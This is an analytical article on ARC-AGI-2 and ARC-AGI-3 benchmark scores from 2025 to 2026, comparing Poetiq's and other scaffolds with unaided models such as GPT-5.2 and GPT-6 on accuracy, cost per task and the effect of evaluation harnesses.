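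The verified run almost certainly used more than one expert. A single expert writes at most ten programs, so each program would have had to cost more than $3 to reach $30.57 per puzzle, while Gemini 3 Pro alone cost only $0.81 per puzzle. With eight experts and 80 programs, the cost would be about 38 cents per program. TechTalks also contrasts the "fewer than two requests" with the two attempts that the ARC rules allow, but a request is a call to the model, while an attempt is an answer submitted for scoring. The solver can make dozens of requests before it submits anything.

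### Did ARC Prize verify the 75%?

In late December 2025, Poetiq reported scoring 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its "X-High" reasoning setting, for less than $8 per task. That was roughly 15 points above its previous best, at about a quarter of the cost of the verified Gemini run. This score also came from the public set.

ARC Prize appears never to have verified Poetiq's 75% result. When Poetiq (2026) announced $45.8 million in funding on January 29, it still described the 75% as a result on the public evaluation set. In March, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* listed the best system on the public leaderboard as one by a developer named Land, which combined GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5 and scored 72.9% at $38.90 per task. A verified 75% would have ranked above it.

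The lower cost is unverified but plausible. Poetiq told The Decoder that X-High was probably cheaper per task than the less intensive "High" setting because it reached correct answers faster. An expert in the loop stops at the first program that fits every example, so a stronger model can cost more per call but less per puzzle if it needs fewer rounds.

Poetiq said it made no adjustments specific to GPT-5.2, but also that the result required changes to the prompt and the code. Those changes may have been general improvements that would help any model. Still, the 75% came from a different solver than the one Poetiq released in November, so the gain over the Gemini version can't all be credited to GPT-5.2.

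### Does the method work outside ARC?

After the GPT-5.2 announcement, one observer objected that Poetiq's approach was specific to ARC and might not carry over to practical work. Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the meta-system behind it was designed for general use.

The published code supports the first half of that reply. The solver needs example pairs with known answers, a rule short enough to write as a Python program, and outputs that a computer can compare exactly. A request to summarise a contract or plan a project provides none of these. ARC Prize also described the scaffolds it had seen by the end of 2025 as domain-specific. It thought techniques such as GEPA and DSPy, which automatically improve the prompts and steps around a model, could make more general scaffolds possible, but only for tasks where something can check the output and return useful feedback.

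Poetiq's results with other models suggest that its method carries over from one model to another. The company reported more than 40% on ARC-AGI-1 for less than a cent per task with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, and good results with xAI's Grok 4 Fast. These results don't show whether the meta-system works on other kinds of tasks. To test that, Poetiq would have to use it to build solvers for unrelated problems and compare each one with its base model alone. TechTalks reported in December 2025 that the company planned to move on to long tasks that draw on a model's knowledge of the world.

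## Did scaffolding or new models close the gap?

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on the semi-private set without a scaffold, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Less than a year earlier, Poetiq had held the record with 54%. The builders of the 2025 scaffolds disagreed about where further gains would come from, and the 2026 scores allow a fair test of their views.

### What the builders expected

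Poetiq holds that language models already contain the knowledge needed for hard problems but lack a reliable way to extract and assemble it. If so, a better procedure around an existing model can achieve what others expect from the next model. TechTalks likewise took Poetiq's record as a sign that progress in reasoning was moving away from simply making models larger.

Berman also held the record with a scaffold, but came to nearly the opposite conclusion. After collecting more than 100,000 examples of reasoning models producing obviously false instructions, Berman argued that the models have "dead reasoning zones" where their logic fails. In Berman's view, a logical economist who learns to program becomes a logical programmer, but a language model learns the logic of mathematics and the logic of code as partly separate skills, so neither transfers fully to an unfamiliar puzzle. A scaffold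 can discard faulty reasoning, but it doesn't fix the model. Berman proposes to do that with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its written reasoning leads to a correct answer, and argues that enough of the right training would make consistent deduction a general skill.

Pang tested one system with several base models and found the newest ones, GPT-5 and Grok 4, much better than their predecessors. Pang didn't take a general position on whether scaffolding or new models closed the gap.

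At the end of 2025, ARC Prize thought that reaching the accuracy required for its grand prize was mainly an engineering problem, but that closing the efficiency gap still required new scientific ideas. It expected general refinement techniques to move "behind the API", into the commercial models that developers call, and specialised scaffolds to keep setting the highest scores on particular tasks. It also said that refinement works only if the base model has enough knowledge of the domain. That fits Poetiq's view, but it implies that a scaffold's success depends on how the model was trained.

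### The verified scores

The table lists scaffolds and unaided models in one sequence. Cost per solved task is the cost per task divided by the score, so it includes money spent on tasks the system failed.

| Date | System | Scaffold | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | None | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 |
| Dec 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Poetiq's | 54% | $30.57 | $56.61 |
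| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 (X-High) | None | 52.9% | $1.90 | $3.59 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (High) | None | 54.2% | $15.72 | $29.00 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.2 with other models | Land's | 72.9% | $38.90 | $53.36 |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, new version | None | 84.6% | $13.62 | $16.10 |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 (reported) | None | 85.0% | $1.87 | $2.20 |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 | None | 92.5% | – | – |
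| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | None | 90.4% | – | – |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 | None | 95.0% | – | – |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | None | 95.8% | – | – |

Poetiq's lead over unaided models disappeared within the month. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports a score of 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* reports 52.9% for the ordinary GPT-5.2 at $1.90 per task. The ordinary version came within about one puzzle of Poetiq's score at a sixteenth of the cost.

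Cost per solved task can make a weak model look more efficient than it is, because the puzzles it solves are mostly the easy ones. The cost of each additional solved puzzle is more informative here. Adding Poetiq's scaffold to Gemini 3 Pro cost about $129 for each extra puzzle solved. Replacing Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.2 added nearly as many solved puzzles for about $5 each. By the same calculation, the earlier scaffolds cost $18 (Pang's) and $211 (Berman's) per extra puzzle relative to Grok 4 alone.

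These prices exclude development costs. Training GPT-5.2 cost far more than writing a scaffold, and a small team could not have done it. In early December 2025, Poetiq's system was the best anyone could run, and customers who needed the extra accuracy had no cheaper way to get it until OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to Poetiq's base model, scored 77.1% according to LLM Stats' *ARC-AGI v2*, an aggregator's table. If that figure is right, it scored 46 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, twice the gain from Poetiq's scaffold. The February version of Google's Deep Think, whose score and cost come from Imbue, scored nearly 40 points higher than its predecessor at less than a fifth of the cost per task.

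The April figures for GPT-5.5 are less well documented than the others, but GPT-5.2, then a new model, had already matched a scaffold cheaply. The list of results gives scores but not costs for the later models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes that model as competitive with earlier leaders "though at slightly higher cost".

By the autumn, even models well below the frontier had outscored the 2025 scaffolds. ARC Prize lists Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at 61.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1%. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4%, higher than both Berman's and Pang's systems.

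Poetiq's system and GPT-5.2 had already matched the average human participant, and GPT-6.2 is about five puzzles short of the human panel's 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* predicted that no system would ever score above 95%, partly because some puzzles might have several valid answers. GPT-6.2 passed that mark by about one puzzle.

ARC Prize was right that closing the accuracy gap would not require a new kind of AI, though the big gains came from model developers rather than outside engineers. Its view of efficiency is harder to judge. GPT-5.2 cost less per solved puzzle than the $5 bonus that ARC Prize had paid its human participants, and Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 Kaggle contest. Efficiency clearly improved, but it is unclear from the scores how much of the improvement required new ideas.

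### The missing scaffolds of 2026

The table has only one scaffold from 2026. Longterm Wiki's *ARC Prize* includes a March copy of the leaderboard, which lists Johan Land as one of the authors of an entry called "GPT-5.2 (Refine.)". This is almost certainly Land's three-model system, which scored about 20 points more than GPT-5.2 alone, at 20 times the cost per task. Some of that gain may come from the models' different strengths rather than from refinement.

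The lack of later entries doesn't show that scaffolds stopped helping, because ARC Prize now verifies outside submissions only in exceptional cases. When Imbue submitted its system for testing on the semi-private set, it learned that ARC Prize had paused evaluation of new community entries. ARC Prize's community leaderboard has only one ARC-AGI-2 entry from 2026, Noemon's self-reported 92.5%. The evidence for scaffolds on newer models therefore comes almost entirely from public puzzles.

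Imbue's experiment is the most useful of these because it used the same scaffold and prompts with three base models. The scaffold starts with a program that copies the input grid unchanged. It then repeatedly picks an earlier program, favouring those with high scores, and asks the model to modify it. It stops after 16 iterations, or sooner if two programs score well enough.

Imbue's scoring addresses two weaknesses that the invented puzzle exposed. It rescales accuracy so that an exact copy of the input earns only 0.2 out of 1. Because a program can fit the examples perfectly and still be wrong, accuracy on the examples counts for 90% of the total. Another 7% comes from a reasoning model's judgement of whether the program suits the test inputs, and the last 3% comes from the program's simplicity, with a penalty for colours and other constants written into the code.

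| Base model | Alone | With Imbue's scaffold | Gain in points | Share of failures removed | Cost per task with scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | 21.9 | 25% | $2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | 27.4 | 42% | $2.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | 7.0 | 59% | $8.71 |

The scaffold added the fewest points to the strongest model, which had few left to gain, but it removed a larger share of that model's failures than of any other model's. This may be because the puzzles a strong model still fails are often ones it can solve on some attempts, so repeated tries help. A weak model fails many puzzles that it would rarely solve however often it tried.

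Even so, the choice of model mattered more than the scaffold. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the scaffold scores 83 points higher than Kimi K2.5 alone. Changing the model accounts for 76 of those points if the model is changed first and 61 if the scaffold is added first, which leaves 7 or 22 for the scaffold. These proportions would not apply to an ordinary upgrade, because Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are much further apart than most successive models.

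Confluence Labs, a startup that also has models write programs, reported 97.9% on the public set at $11.77 per task. It attributes the result to presenting puzzles in a form that resembles the model's training data, letting the model build on its earlier work over a long session, and giving it a precise way to measure success. Its announcement gives no score for the base model alone, so the scaffold's contribution is unknown.

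Familiarity with the public puzzles may inflate both results. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 88.1% on the public set. LLM Stats lists it at 77.1%, which appears to be its semi-private score. ARC Prize would reject a scaffold whose public and semi-private scores differed by that much. If Imbue's scaffold removed the same share of failures on the semi-private set as on the public set, it would score about 91%, higher than any system in the table before July. This is only a guess, because the semi-private tests are missing.

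It is also unclear how much of these gains comes just from running code. When ARC Prize tests models alone on ARC-AGI-2, it gives them no tools, while Imbue and Confluence Labs execute the programs their models write. A model with a code interpreter and no other help would be a fairer baseline for both systems. Imbue also tried evolving rules in natural language only, but saw no significant improvement and a large increase in cost, which weakens Berman's case for abandoning Python.

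### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 successor to ARC-AGI-2, replaces static puzzles with turn-based games. A player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number that people needed.

A model can't play these games without some code to pass moves and screens back and forth, which ARC Prize calls a harness. The choice of harness greatly affected scores. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the strongest version of GPT-6 had a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

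Those two scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is as striking when the setting is the same:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |

The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter carries the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the record when it grows too long.

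In July, OpenAI had pressed for the harness to retain the model's reasoning and summarise old material. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol struggled in the official harness of the time, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Enabling both features raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

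These settings let the model work as OpenAI trained it to. Unlike Poetiq's scaffold, they don't generate rival solutions, check them against known answers or take a vote. They also contain nothing about the games. They made the model cheaper to run, whereas Poetiq's scaffold multiplied its base model's cost by 38. Chollet made a similar distinction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

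There is still a case for the plainer test, because ARC Prize wants a common interface for comparing developers and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

The ARC-AGI-3 result provides little evidence about scaffolds for ARC-AGI-2, where a model sees the whole puzzle at once and answers in a single response, so it has no earlier turns to forget. But two general-purpose ways of running the same model on ARC-AGI-3 produced scores 37 points apart, so "the model alone" is a less precise description than it sounds.

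Scaffolds written for the games also did well, and sooner. In mid-July, the ARC Prize community leaderboard listed a score of 99.0% on the public games for Sergey Rodionov's coding agent, which writes a Python simulation of each game, checks it and plans with it. The run cost $400. GPT-6 reached that level seven weeks later, on hidden games. Access to code was not enough by itself. In May, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, an existing agent with memory and code execution, and it scored 5.2% on the public games at a cost of $2,912. The leaderboard doesn't list the base models, so the difference may come as much from the models as from the design of the agents.

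### Refinement inside the model

A reasoning model can run something like a refinement loop without outside code by proposing, checking and revising a solution within one response. ARC Prize suggests viewing a model's written reasoning as a program in natural language, and quotes an example in which Claude Opus 4.5 flags that its solution might not satisfy a puzzle's constraints and sets out to re-examine it. This kind of check is less reliable than running Python, but it can also assess whether a rule makes sense, which a cell-by-cell comparison can't.

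Reinforcement learning should strengthen this habit, because a model that catches its own mistakes reaches the right answer more often and so earns more reward. Berman called for this kind of training, yet part of what it teaches is the procedure that Berman's scaffold imposed from outside. A developer can also use a scaffold to find solutions to practice puzzles and then train the next model on them. The developer pays for that search once, while Poetiq's customers pay for a search on every puzzle. This may be one reason new models reached the scaffolds' scores so cheaply.

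It also makes the dispute harder to settle. If GPT-5.2 did better because it had learned to use its existing knowledge, Poetiq was right about the problem and Berman about the solution. If it did better because it knew more, Poetiq was wrong about the problem too. OpenAI disclosed little about the model beyond improvements "across the board, including in pretraining", as *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. They also can't tell whether ARC Prize's prediction about refinement behind the API came literally true, with AI developers running their own refinement loops between a customer's request and the answer.

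The scores do show a limit to what Poetiq's search could get from Gemini 3 Pro. Poetiq's system left 46% of the semi-private puzzles unsolved, and GPT-6 later missed only 5%. GPT-6 alone must therefore have solved at least 49 or so puzzles, 41% of the set, that Poetiq's system could not. Gemini 3 Pro may have had the knowledge to solve some of them, but a search costing $30 per puzzle didn't find the solutions.
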